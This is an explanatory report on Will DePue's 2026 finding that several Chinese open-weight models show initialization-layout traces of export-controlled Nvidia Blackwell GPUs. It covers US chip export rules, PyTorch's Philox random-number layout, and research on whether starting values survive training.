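# Checking Chip Export Controls from Published AI Model Weights: Will DePue's 2026 Report and Its Uses

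## Chips, export rules and open-weight models

On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported that six AI models from four Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group) carry numerical traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Companies need a US government licence to export those chips to China, and nobody has reported one. DePue used only files that the developers had put online. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, he argues that the traces point to access to Blackwell hardware, but concedes that they do not establish where the chips were, how the developers came to use them, or whether anyone violated the controls. His finding raises the broader question of whether outsiders can use downloadable model files to check if export controls are working.

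### Two generations of Nvidia chips

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Nvidia originally designed its GPUs to draw three-dimensional scenes in video games, according to an AFP article that China Money Network ran in November 2026. GPUs also suit AI, because training a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and that work splits into thousands of pieces that can run at the same time. To train a leading model, a developer links hundreds or thousands of GPUs in a data center and runs them for weeks or months.

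Nvidia's Hopper generation of data-center chips includes the H100 of 2022 and the H200 of 2024. The two share the same processing die, but the H200 has more and faster memory, according to the Washington think tank Institute for Progress in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Nvidia also made two cut-down Hopper chips for Chinese buyers, the H800 and the weaker H20, to fit successive versions of the US export rules. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300, as well as the GB200 and GB300, which combine Blackwell GPUs with a general-purpose Nvidia processor.

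Blackwell's advantage over Hopper depends on the task. Nvidia has advertised a thirtyfold gain over the H200, a Hopper chip, in running finished models, but the Institute for Progress regards that figure as comparing Blackwell's best case with Hopper's worst. For training, the think tank calculated in December 2025 that an H200 delivers about 70 percent of the performance per dollar of Blackwell's B300 at eight-bit precision, so a Hopper cluster with equal computing power costs roughly 50 percent more. The gap widens if a developer can train with four-bit numbers, which Blackwell supports in hardware and Hopper does not. A Chinese company with enough Hopper chips can therefore still train a strong model at a higher cost, so a model's quality is poor evidence of which chips trained it. When the think tank made this comparison, it knew of no published model from any country that had been trained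 on Blackwell. DeepSeek released the earliest of the six models in DePue's report about four months later.

### How a model gets its numbers

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The developer's software sets the weights during training. It gives the model a passage of text, has it predict what comes next, and measures the error. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight in that direction. The software repeats this with new text until it has gone through trillions of words.

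The procedure needs somewhere to begin. Before the first nudge, the software gives every weight a starting value, a step that engineers call initialization. Setting all the weights to zero would not work, and neither would any other single number, because parts of the model that begin alike receive identical corrections and stay alike forever. The software therefore draws the starting values at random, often from a bell curve centered on zero and narrow enough that signals neither die out nor blow up on their way through the model. If *w*₀ is the starting value of one weight and Δ is the sum of everything training later does to it, the finished weight is

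*w* = *w*₀ + Δ.

A person who downloads the model sees only *w*. Whether some of *w*₀ is still detectable in it depends on how large Δ is and on whether Δ has erased the original pattern or only masked it.

The method depends on how computers produce random numbers. They usually use a pseudorandom generator, a formula that turns a single number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random but is completely determined by the seed. Reusing a seed reproduces the sequence, so engineers can rerun an experiment from the same starting point. Someone who guesses the seed correctly, and who also knows the formula and how the software and chip apply it, can regenerate all the starting values of a model with hundreds of billions of weights and compare them with the finished weights.

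That comparison requires the weights, and many developers keep theirs on their own servers and sell access to the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The download contains the weights, in named tables of known dimensions, and a description of how the model combines them. It normally does not include training data, logs of the training run, invoices or any mention of a data center. Some developers name their hardware anyway. DeepSeek, for example, disclosed that it trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on H800s. Such disclosures are voluntary, and outsiders have to take them on trust unless they can check them against the weights. Developers cannot in practice recall the copies people have downloaded, so investigators can examine an old model with techniques invented after its release.

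### What the US rules require

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the export controls. It issued its original controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which extended them to the H800. The rules cover chips according to their performance, not their brand name. The relevant entries on the control list are 3A090 and 4A090. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the licence requirement for these entries also applies to the operations in other countries of companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent.

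The export rules measure chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion sixteen-bit operations per second, so its TPP is nearly 16,000. A B200's is about 36,000. The controls begin far below both. The Institute for Progress puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the threshold, and even the H20 needs a licence.

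Exports that require a licence can still be approved, depending on how BIS reviews the applications. Until January 2026 it reviewed applications to export advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, so applicants could expect a refusal. In November 2025 the Trump administration decided against exporting a reduced version of Blackwell. On 8 December, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government. BIS put the new policy into force on 15 January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under this rule BIS considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and the MI325X meet both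 conditions. The presumption of denial remains for all chips above the limits, including Blackwell chips and AMD's newer MI355X, which exceed both.

Even for an H200, the exporter must certify several things. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Exports must not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American buyers. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A US-headquartered laboratory with no financial tie to the deal must test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no faster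 than the application states.

The government collects its 25 percent through a tariff on chips in the same performance class, which can apply when they enter the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) links this tariff to the licensing rule introduced alongside it. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, as the law firm Covington points out in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026), and anyone shipping the same chip to China from a third country still faces the presumption of denial. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so an H200 bound for a Chinese buyer has to enter the United States for testing and then leave again.

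Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in the bureau's announcement that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen American technology. The Institute for Progress had warned shortly before that Chinese factories cannot meet domestic demand, so every H200 sold would add to China's computing power instead of replacing a Chinese chip. The dispute has so far mattered less in practice than either side expected. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* that by late November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China even though it held some licences, and that Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, had held back approval for about 600,000 of them.

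### Shipping a chip and renting one

All of these rules concern the movement of hardware. When a company rents out computing power, the chip stays in a data center in, say, Malaysia, and the customer in Shenzhen logs in. BIS said in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network does not fall under the export regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese developer could thus train a model on Blackwell chips without anyone exporting one to China, provided that the data center had acquired its hardware lawfully. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the advisory firm Hutong Research, estimated for Kok and colleagues that overseas data centers supply about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies.

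BIS later announced controls meant to stop companies from getting around the shipping rules through data centers in third countries, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that supplies Chinese-headquartered companies with large amounts of computing power. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned recipients, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

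All six of DePue's models came out before that date, so a Blackwell trace in any of them is equally consistent with smuggling and with a rental contract that broke no rule at the time.

### Why officials have trouble seeing the chips

BIS learns from a licence application what an exporter intends to ship and to whom, but it learns much less about where the chip goes after it is resold. Customs records do not fill this gap. *No Red Flags* (2026), by Nanos, Patel and Sherman of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how customs records treat a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China. Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import from Taiwan because it goes by where goods were made. No single entry shows the full route. The customs category also combines AI servers with ordinary, unrestricted ones, so analysts have to guess the contents from the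 average price.

Renting chips leaves even less evidence at the border, because the Chinese customer imports nothing. The data center's operator knows who the customer is, but the data center may be in a country whose government has no duty to share that information with the US government. It may even be in the United States, since Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can lawfully build data centers there and use them from abroad.

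The remaining sources are the developer and the intelligence services. The developer has little reason to disclose that it used a chip that needs a licence, and the public can rarely examine the intelligence services' evidence. American officials and journalists had said before November 2026 that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were using Blackwell chips but, as Unemployment Labs notes, they had published no technical evidence that a third party could check.

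DePue worked on the problem from outside government. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) cites TechCrunch's description of Unemployment Labs as a nonprofit that DePue leads. The group has no power to enter a data center or demand a company's records. Its evidence comes from the published weights, not from leaks or insiders, so anyone with the same files and enough computing power can try to repeat the analysis. Relying on the weights alone also limits what the analysis can show. At best, they preserve a property of the hardware at one moment before training, when a chip filled the empty model with random numbers.

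## How a chip's layout enters a model's starting values

A seed determines which random numbers a generator produces, but not where each number goes in the model. A GPU fills a table of weights using hundreds of thousands of threads that run in parallel, each drawing from its own list of random numbers. Which number ends up in which cell therefore depends on how many threads share the work, whereas a computer that filled the table one cell at a time would place the numbers in order. DePue's method relies on the fact that Hopper and Blackwell chips use different numbers of threads.

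Changing the number of threads moves almost every starting value in a large table to a different cell. A better-known hardware effect is much subtler. The same model can give slightly different outputs on different chips because they add long sums in different orders and round along the way, and these differences usually begin in the last digits.

### Philox, a generator without a queue

Most older generators are serial. They compute each internal state from the one before, *s*ₙ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₙ), so a program that wants the millionth number normally has to work through the 999,999 before it. That is awkward for 300,000 threads that all want numbers at once. Salmon, Moraes and colleagues, in *Parallel Random Numbers* (2011), proposed a family of generators without this chain. In a "counter-based" generator, the *n*th number is

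*x*ₙ = *b*ₖ(*n*),

where *b* is a scrambling function and the key *k* selects one version of it. Any thread can compute any number directly, in any order, without knowing what the other threads have drawn.

The idea comes from encryption, where ciphers scramble blocks of data under a secret key in much the same way. Salmon and colleagues developed their generators at D. E. Shaw Research for simulations of biological molecules on a special-purpose supercomputer. One of these generators, Philox, is faster than a cipher but lacks its security. It multiplies numbers, splits each product into high and low halves, and mixes the halves. The version relevant here turns each counter value into four random 32-bit numbers.

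Salmon and colleagues ran a standard battery of 106 statistical tests on Philox, including on sequences they had spliced together from different keys and counters, and it passed them all. An investigator who guesses the wrong key or counter will therefore get numbers that look unrelated to the right ones, with no partial match to show that the guess was close.

Under the 2011 paper's approach, programmers can derive *n* either from the machine, such as the number of the thread doing the work, or from the problem itself, such as the identity of a particle in a simulation. Deriving it from the problem gives the same results on every machine, which the paper calls "a boon for debugging and repeatability". For a table of weights, this would mean using each cell's position as the counter. Cell 5,000 would then get the same number on every chip, leaving no hardware fingerprint.

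PyTorch, the open-source library whose random-number routines DePue examined, uses the thread number. Its developers brought Philox into one of the library's basic random-fill functions in *Move THCTensor_(uniform) to ATen (#20292)*, and noted that the function would now produce different random numbers than before. They arranged the new code to make the best use of the GPU's memory bandwidth, so the fingerprint is a by-product of writing the code for speed.

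### Which thread fills which cell

PyTorch uses the seed as Philox's key and builds the counter from the thread's number and the thread's position in its list. Suppose there are *T* threads, numbered from 0 to *T* − 1, and the array's cells are also numbered from 0. Thread *t* takes four numbers from its list and writes them into cells *t*, *t* + *T*, *t* + 2*T* and *t* + 3*T*. It then takes four more and continues from cell *t* + 4*T*, until it reaches the end of the array. Neighboring threads write to neighboring cells at the same time, which suits GPU memory.

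Seen from the cell's side, position *i* receives

item ⌊*i*/*T*⌋ from thread (*i* mod *T*),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number, "mod" means the remainder after division, and each thread's list starts with item 0. The software also converts the raw random numbers into values from a bell curve and scales them to the width the developer has chosen, but neither step moves a number to another cell. The resulting order is the layout. Once the developer has fixed the seed and the size of the array, *T* is the only quantity in the formula that varies with the chip.

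Owen illustrates the rule with an example from DePue's report, in which 48 workers fill a row of boxes and then 40 workers with the same lists fill it again. The formula gives these results for a few positions:

| Position | With 48 threads | With 40 threads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | thread 0, item 0 | thread 0, item 0 |
| 39 | thread 39, item 0 | thread 39, item 0 |
| 40 | thread 40, item 0 | thread 0, item 1 |
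| 48 | thread 0, item 1 | thread 8, item 1 |
| 96 | thread 0, item 2 | thread 16, item 2 |
| 240 | thread 0, item 5 | thread 0, item 6 |

The two layouts agree only at positions 0 to 39. Suppose position *i* receives item *j* from thread *t* in both layouts. Then *i* = 48*j* + *t* and *i* = 40*j* + *t*, so 8*j* = 0 and *j* must be 0. Only the first item on each thread's list can therefore land in the same place, and with 40 threads those items fill positions 0 to 39. At position 240 both layouts return to thread 0, but *j* is 5 in the 48-thread layout and 6 in the 40-thread layout.

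According to Owen, 6 percent of the values stay in place in the report's version of the example. The formula gives this share for a row of about 650 boxes, since 40 is roughly 6 percent of 650. In a longer row the share would be smaller, because the number of matching positions stays at 40.

### From processing units to thread counts

An Nvidia chip groups its threads into processing units called streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. PyTorch decides how many threads to use by asking how many SMs the chip has and how many threads each SM can hold. The rule appears in *rng_prims.py*, a file in PyTorch's source code whose developers copied it from the library's main GPU code. It works as follows for an array of *N* weights:

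1. PyTorch bundles threads into blocks of 256.
2. It divides the maximum number of threads per SM by 256, to find how many blocks fit on one SM. On the Hopper and Blackwell data-center chips the maximum is 2,048, so eight blocks fit.
3. It multiplies the blocks per SM by the number of SMs, which gives the most blocks it will use.
4. If the array is small enough to need fewer blocks than that, at one thread per weight, it uses only as many as the array needs.

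For a large array, the thread count is therefore 256 × 8 = 2,048 times the number of SMs. The counts that Owen takes from DePue's report follow directly:

| Chips | SMs | Thread count for a large array |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

An array of 400 million weights is about the size of a table that holds 4,000 numbers for each of 100,000 words and word fragments. To fill it, each thread writes about 1,480 weights on a Hopper chip with 132 SMs and about 1,320 on a B200. As in the toy example, the two layouts agree only in the first 270,336 positions, or 0.07 percent of the array. The B200 and GB200 layouts agree only in the first 303,104 positions, or 0.08 percent. Someone who has the right seed but assumes the wrong chip will therefore put more than 99.9 percent of the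 numbers in the wrong positions.

A small error in the SM count is almost as bad as a large one. For a chip with 148 SMs, a guess of 147 does about as badly as a guess of 132, because any difference in *T* leaves only the first item on each list in place. If enough of the starting values survive in a finished model, a plot of the match against the assumed SM count should show a single spike. *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* (Jones, 2026) describes a chart from DePue's report in which the match peaks at 132 SMs for DeepSeek-V3, 148 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 152 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

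### Chips with the same layout

The rule depends only on the number of SMs in the chip and the number of threads each SM can hold. Memory size, memory speed and date of manufacture don't affect it. The H100 SXM and the H200 have different memory but both have 132 SMs, so with the same seed and software they put every number in the same cell. The B200 and B300 also match each other, as do the GB200 and GB300. Two individual B200s produce identical layouts too, so the hardware fingerprint can indicate a class of chip but not a particular chip or shipment.

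Within the Hopper group, this ambiguity hides a legal difference. A layout of 132 SMs fits both the H100 and the H800, but the H800 came under the export controls a year later than the H100. Unemployment Labs therefore relies on the developers' own disclosures where it identifies a Hopper chip as an H800. Confusing a B200 with a B300 matters less, because both need a licence for export to China.

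The thread count is also not unique to Nvidia. AMD's MI300X can produce the 148 and 152 layouts if its operator configures it to use that many processing units. But many Nvidia gaming chips hold at most 1,536 threads per SM, and no whole number of such SMs adds up to 303,104 or 311,296 threads.

### Why small arrays carry no trace

The fourth step of PyTorch's rule removes the difference between chips when an array is small. A 512 by 512 array has 262,144 weights, fewer than the 270,336 threads that a Hopper chip can use. PyTorch gives each weight its own thread, and each thread writes the first item on its list. The same happens on Blackwell chips, so all three layouts are identical.

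In an array slightly above the limit, only the values at the end differ. With 300,000 cells, a Hopper chip has to reuse some threads to fill the last 29,664 cells, while both kinds of Blackwell chip have a thread for every cell. Such an array could distinguish Hopper from Blackwell, but not a B200 from a GB200.

When the software fills several arrays in a row, PyTorch moves the starting point in every thread's list forward after each one, so that the next array gets fresh numbers. The length of this step is the number of items each thread has just used, rounded up to a multiple of four. For the array of 400 million weights, it is 1,480 items on a chip with 132 SMs, 1,320 on one with 148 and 1,288 on one with 152.

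The next small array will therefore contain different numbers on each chip, even though its layout is the same. An investigator could learn something from this only by knowing everything the software had drawn beforehand, because they couldn't otherwise tell a different chip from a different starting point. With a large array, the investigator can try many starting points, and only the right thread count will make the whole array fit. The different starting points also remove the small overlap between layouts, because once two chips have moved forward by different amounts, their next large arrays have no draw in the same position.

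### What the mechanism takes for granted

The layout depends on the GPU only if the developer generates the starting values on one. PyTorch can also generate them on a CPU, which has no SMs, and copy them to the GPUs afterward. The layout then carries no information about the GPUs. If a developer generates the values on a B200 and moves the model to a cluster of H800s, the values keep their Blackwell layout. The fingerprint therefore identifies the chip that generated the starting values, which may not be the chip that trained the model.

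The developer must also use PyTorch's standard routine, or one that assigns the random numbers to cells in the same way. A routine that took the counter from the cell's position would remove the difference between chips. The PyTorch version also matters, as the switch to Philox shows. Jones notes that PyTorch's documentation does not guarantee identical results from identical seeds across versions, across platforms or between processors and GPUs. An investigator must therefore reproduce the software environment as well as the seed.

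Large models add another difficulty because developers often split their arrays, which can be too big or too slow for one chip to handle. The engineering blog MegaCpp describes a common arrangement on eight H200s, in which each chip holds one eighth of an array's rows or columns. If each chip also fills its own share, the formula applies separately to each share, with positions counted from the start of that share. The number of chips in the cluster does not change *T*, but how the developer divides the array determines which cells the formula groups together.

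Splitting a table by rows keeps each chip's numbers in one continuous stretch, while splitting it by columns interleaves them. If a table has 8,192 columns and eight chips take 1,024 each, every row of the assembled table contains 1,024 numbers from the first chip, then 1,024 from the second, and so on. Anyone looking for the layout has to undo the interleaving first. The chips usually have different seeds, because with the same seed and shares of equal size they would all produce the same numbers. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's training software, says that full determinism generally requires the same number of GPUs, the same way of splitting the model and the same library versions.

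Splitting a table of weights among chips can even remove the trace. A table of 1,024 by 2,048 weights has about 2.1 million cells, enough to tell all three layouts apart if one chip fills it. If eight chips split the table equally, each fills an array of 262,144 cells, which is below the Hopper limit.

When one of these conditions fails, usually no candidate matches, so the lack of a match is weak evidence about a developer's hardware. An accidental false match for Blackwell is much less likely, because something would have to distribute the numbers among exactly 303,104 or 311,296 threads. A strong match at either count is therefore hard to explain without a chip, or a deliberate setting, that produces that count.

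The seed is the remaining unknown. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Load Pytorch weights and see what seed it was trained on*, a user asked whether the weights reveal it. The reply was that they do not, unless the developer has stored the seed and supplies a script that draws the same values in a known environment. The seed cannot be read directly from the weights, but an investigator can guess combinations of seed and thread count and check each one. Unemployment Labs tried about 6 trillion combinations. PyTorch accepts seeds of up to 64 bits, which allows about 18 quintillion values, so even if every guess had used the same layout, the search would have covered less than a millionth of them. Such a search can succeed because engineers tend to choose short, memorable seeds such as 42 or 1234. A 64-bit seed picked at random would almost certainly have fallen outside the search, whatever chip generated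 the starting values.

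## Experiments on whether starting values survive training

A correct guess of the seed and thread count produces a match only if training has left part of the starting values in the published weights. Training leaves some weights alone, such as those for vocabulary entries that never occur in the training text, and these can keep their starting pattern almost perfectly. It adjusts the others hundreds of thousands of times, so any trace of their starting values is likely to be faint. A faint trace can still be enough for a match, because an investigator can compare hundreds of millions of weights at once.

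### How faint a trace can be

An investigator can measure the match between regenerated starting values and finished weights by their correlation, ρ. It is 1 if the two lists rise and fall in exact proportion and close to 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. Chance alone gives two unrelated lists of *N* numbers a correlation of around 1/√*N* in one direction or the other, and statisticians call this typical amount of chance variation one sigma. A correlation of ρ is therefore

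ρ × √*N* sigma

away from zero. For an array of 400 million weights, √*N* is 20,000, so a correlation of 0.001 amounts to 20 sigma.

The threshold has to be high because the search tries 6 trillion combinations, and Unemployment Labs expects the best accidental match among them to reach about 8 sigma. In an array of 400 million weights, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.0004. At this level the starting values account for less than a millionth of the variation in the finished weights, far too little to see in a plot.

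### Vocabulary entries that never occur

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Its input table has one row of weights for each token, and the software looks up the row whenever the token occurs. Training corrects only the rows that the software looks up, so the row for a token that never occurs receives no correction.

Such tokens exist because developers usually build the vocabulary separately from the model, often from a smaller and different collection of text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for them in many open-weight models and found pieces of Reddit usernames, placeholders reserved for later use, and byte values that the standard encoding of text never produces. They tested whether each model could repeat these tokens when prompted, and typically 0.1 to 1 percent of a model's vocabulary failed.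 The count ranged from 6 tokens in Jamba v0.1 to 3,161 in Gemma 2B. Some of these tokens may have occurred a few times in training, so failing the test does not prove that a token's row is untouched. Developers also pad the table to a convenient size, for example from 50,257 rows to 50,304, and no text can map to the extra rows.

Even a few unused rows are strong evidence if they keep the pattern of their starting values. A single row of 4,000 numbers whose correlation with its starting values is near 1 gives a result of about 63 sigma (√4,000). A hundred such rows, which make up 0.1 percent of a vocabulary of 100,000, give more than 600 sigma.

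However, the rows must be far enough into the table to distinguish one chip from another. Hopper and Blackwell layouts agree in the first 270,336 positions, which cover the first 67 rows of a table this wide. An unused row among those 67 could confirm the seed but would not reveal the thread count.

Whether starting values survive also depends heavily on whether the model has a separate output table. A model uses one table to read tokens and another to score each token as a possible next word, though some developers use the same table for both. Training adjusts every output row at every step because it lowers the scores of all the tokens that did not come next. In a shared table, even the row for a token that never occurs therefore keeps changing. Land and Bartolo point out that these corrections are similar for all unused tokens. An investigator could in principle subtract the average of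 the unused rows and look for starting values in what remains, but that is harder than reading an untouched row.

### What weight decay does to an unused row

Most developers use weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step to keep the weights from growing too large. In AdamW, a widely used optimizer (the rule that turns calculated errors into adjustments), this factor is 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate, or step size, and λ is the decay setting. A row that receives no corrections shrinks after *T* steps to

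(1 − ηλ)ᵀ ≈ exp(−ηλ*T*)

of its original size. If the learning rate varies, the exponent is λ times the sum of the learning rates over all steps. This exponent is the total decay.

With an average learning rate of 0.0002, a decay setting of 0.1 and one million steps, the total decay is 0.0002 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 20. This multiplies each starting value by exp(−20), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so a value of 0.02 ends up at about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. An investigator who regenerates 0.02 and looks for the same bits in the published file will not find them. But every number in the row has shrunk by the same factor, so a value that began twice as large as its neighbor is still twice as large. The correlation with the starting values stays at 1, apart from rounding.

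In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the shrinkage in OLMoE-1B-7B, a model whose training text is also public. They found 251 rows with a length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) below one millionth. None of these rows' tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens, while the rows of all tokens that did occur had lengths between 0.11 and 0.60. The learning-rate schedule implied a total decay of 26 to 27, and 250 of the 251 rows had lengths between 3.2 and 3.5 × 10⁻¹², which corresponds to a decay of 26.3. Liu and colleagues were studying training failures and measured only the rows' lengths, so they did not compare the rows with regenerated starting values. The close agreement in length is still good evidence that only decay had acted on these rows.

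These rows are common in published models. Among 291 open-weight repositories, Liu and colleagues found near-zero rows for tokens that text can produce in 67 of the 190 models with separate tables, and in none of the 101 with a shared table. This count misses rows that survived at full size. OLMo 2's developers, for instance, exempt the vocabulary table from weight decay, so an unused input row in such a model should keep its starting values exactly. Fine-tuned models inherit the shrunken rows from their base model and would also carry that model's trace.

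### Rounding and number formats

Developers often publish weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits but can represent extremely small numbers. Rounding to bfloat16 changes each value by at most 0.4 percent, which leaves the correlation of an unused row above 0.9999. The older float16 format keeps more digits but has a much narrower range. Its smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so converting the row from the example above to float16 would turn every entry into zero and destroy the trace.

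Even bfloat16 begins to lose digits below about 10⁻³⁸, a threshold that a starting value of 0.02 reaches at a total decay of about 83. Liu and colleagues found rows with lengths down to 10⁻³⁶ in released files. In a row of 4,000 numbers with that length, the typical entry is just above that threshold.

Eight-bit and four-bit formats usually store one scaling factor for each block of weights. If a block contains only weights from an unused row, the factor can fit their tiny values and the pattern remains. If the block also contains weights from ordinary rows, the factor fits their larger values and the unused row's weights round to zero.

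Coarse rounding does less harm to ordinary weights. If a developer published only the sign of each weight, and the weights followed a bell curve, the signs would still have a correlation of √(2/π), about 0.8, with the full values. Any faint correlation with the starting values would be multiplied by the same factor, so a 20-sigma match would become a 16-sigma match.

The number format used during training also affects the decay. If the software kept the weights only in bfloat16, a weight multiplied by 0.99998 would round back to its original value, cancelling the decay. Developers commonly avoid this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights during training.

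### Ordinary weights

In July 2026, four months before he published his findings about the Chinese models, DePue placed an image in the starting values of a small network, and it was still visible after training. The only setting reported to erase it was AdamW with high weight decay.

The demonstration is easy to understand, but looking for an image by eye is a crude test. A person cannot see the image at a correlation of 0.01, while a computer that knows the starting values would detect that correlation at 200 sigma across 400 million weights. The image's disappearance under high weight decay therefore does not prove that the starting values were unrecoverable.

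A natural objection is that small networks say little about large ones, which train for much longer on far more text. The decay calculation suggests that size matters less than it seems. Weight decay shrinks the starting part of an ordinary weight just as it shrinks an unused row, but training keeps adding corrections, so the weight as a whole stays at a normal size. If the corrections are unrelated to the starting values, and the finished weights are about as spread out as the starting ones, the correlation is roughly exp(−total decay). For 400 million weights this gives:

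| Total decay | Share of the starting value left | Strength of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 percent | 135 sigma |
| 8 | 0.03 percent | 7 sigma |
| 10 | 0.005 percent | 1 sigma |
| 20 | 0.0000002 percent | far below 1 sigma |

The trace of the starting values becomes indistinguishable from noise at a total decay of about 8. Comparing a trillion weights instead of 400 million would raise that limit only to about 12, because the trace shrinks exponentially while the benefit of more weights grows with the square root of their number. In OLMoE-1B-7B, which has a total decay of 26, the unused rows would be practically the only place to look for the trace.

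Total decay depends on the number of training steps, and a developer who processes more text per step needs fewer steps. At a learning rate of 0.0002 and a decay setting of 0.1, a run of 250,000 steps has a total decay of 5, even if it covers trillions of tokens. A very large model trained in large batches can therefore keep more of its starting values than a smaller one trained in many small steps. The calculation is only a guide, because the corrections made during training depend partly on where each weight began and could strengthen or weaken the trace of the starting values.

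In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) studied a related effect in image-recognition networks by varying the overall size of the starting values and measuring how much the trained network still depended on it. Networks trained at a low learning rate with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest common optimizer, all learned their training images almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new images fell from 85.0 percent for the smallest starting values to 58.6 percent for the largest. Extending training to 5,000 passes through the data made little difference. Under Adam, AdamW and a newer optimizer called Muon, the gap was only 4 to 5 percentage points. With SGD, combining a higher learning rate with a penalty on large weights reduced the gap to 0.3 points.

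For the part of this effect that comes from decay, Das and colleagues propose measuring training progress by the decay setting times the summed learning rates, the same quantity that determines how much an unused row shrinks. They measured the influence of the starting values' size, not their pattern, so their result for Adam without weight decay need not conflict with DePue's image, which reportedly only high decay erased. An optimizer can bring every network's weights to about the same overall size and still leave their relative pattern partly intact, just as an unused row can lose nearly all its length and keep its direction.

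### Traces in a model's behavior

Starting values can also affect a trained model's behavior. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained models on identical data and could still tell which model had generated a text, in some cases even when the training runs differed only in their random seeds. A more direct test has to compare a trained model with the same model before training.

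Tong, Wang and colleagues made that comparison in *SeedPrints* (2025). They started from the observation that untrained language models choose some tokens more often than others, even when the input is random. In *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), Li, Tong and colleagues traced the cause to the network's layers, which push the internal representations of different inputs toward one shared direction set by the random starting values. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights, changing the seed from 42 to 43 changed the token the model chose most often.

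The SeedPrints test feeds the same random inputs to two models and finds the outputs that both score lowest on average. For each one, it checks whether the inputs that raise the score in one model also tend to raise it in the other. The test classifies the models as having a common origin if pure noise would produce such correlations less than 1 percent of the time.

Tong and colleagues trained small 12-layer models from four seeds, each on about 10 billion tokens. The test linked every trained model to its own starting point and none to the starting point of another, although all had seen the same text in the same order. When the test used the models' internal values, the probability of a chance result for the correct pairs in the Llama-style models ranged from about 1 in 2 billion to about 1 in 350. For one wrong pair in a second family, modeled on Qwen, the probability was as low as 2.6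 percent, which would have counted as a match under the more common 5 percent threshold. The average correlation between the token preferences of the untrained and trained models was tiny, about 0.006, but it leveled off during training instead of falling to the random baseline.

The test also recognized descendants of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, after up to 500 billion tokens of further training. The result was weakest, at 0.002, for CodeLlama-7B, the model with the most additional training. On a benchmark of 58 models, SeedPrints separated related from unrelated pairs almost perfectly, about as well as two older methods, but it did less well when the original was the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. These larger tests compare one trained model with another, so they do not show that anything survived from before training. Tong and colleagues warn in the version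 for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations that detection after fine-tuning is considerably easier. Their evidence for survival from a random start comes from the small models. Li and colleagues note that nobody on the team has tested the effect above 7 billion weights.

One of the older methods that Tong and colleagues ran for comparison is more relevant to the search for chips because it compares the weights themselves. Across all weights, each small Llama-style model had a similarity of 0.58 with its own starting point, where 1 means identical direction. They counted this as a failed detection because the method's usual threshold is 0.8. Trained models from different seeds still scored about 0.3, so part of the 0.58 is common to all such models. The rest suggests that much of the starting pattern remained after 10 billion tokens, a much stronger trace than the one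 in the models' behavior.

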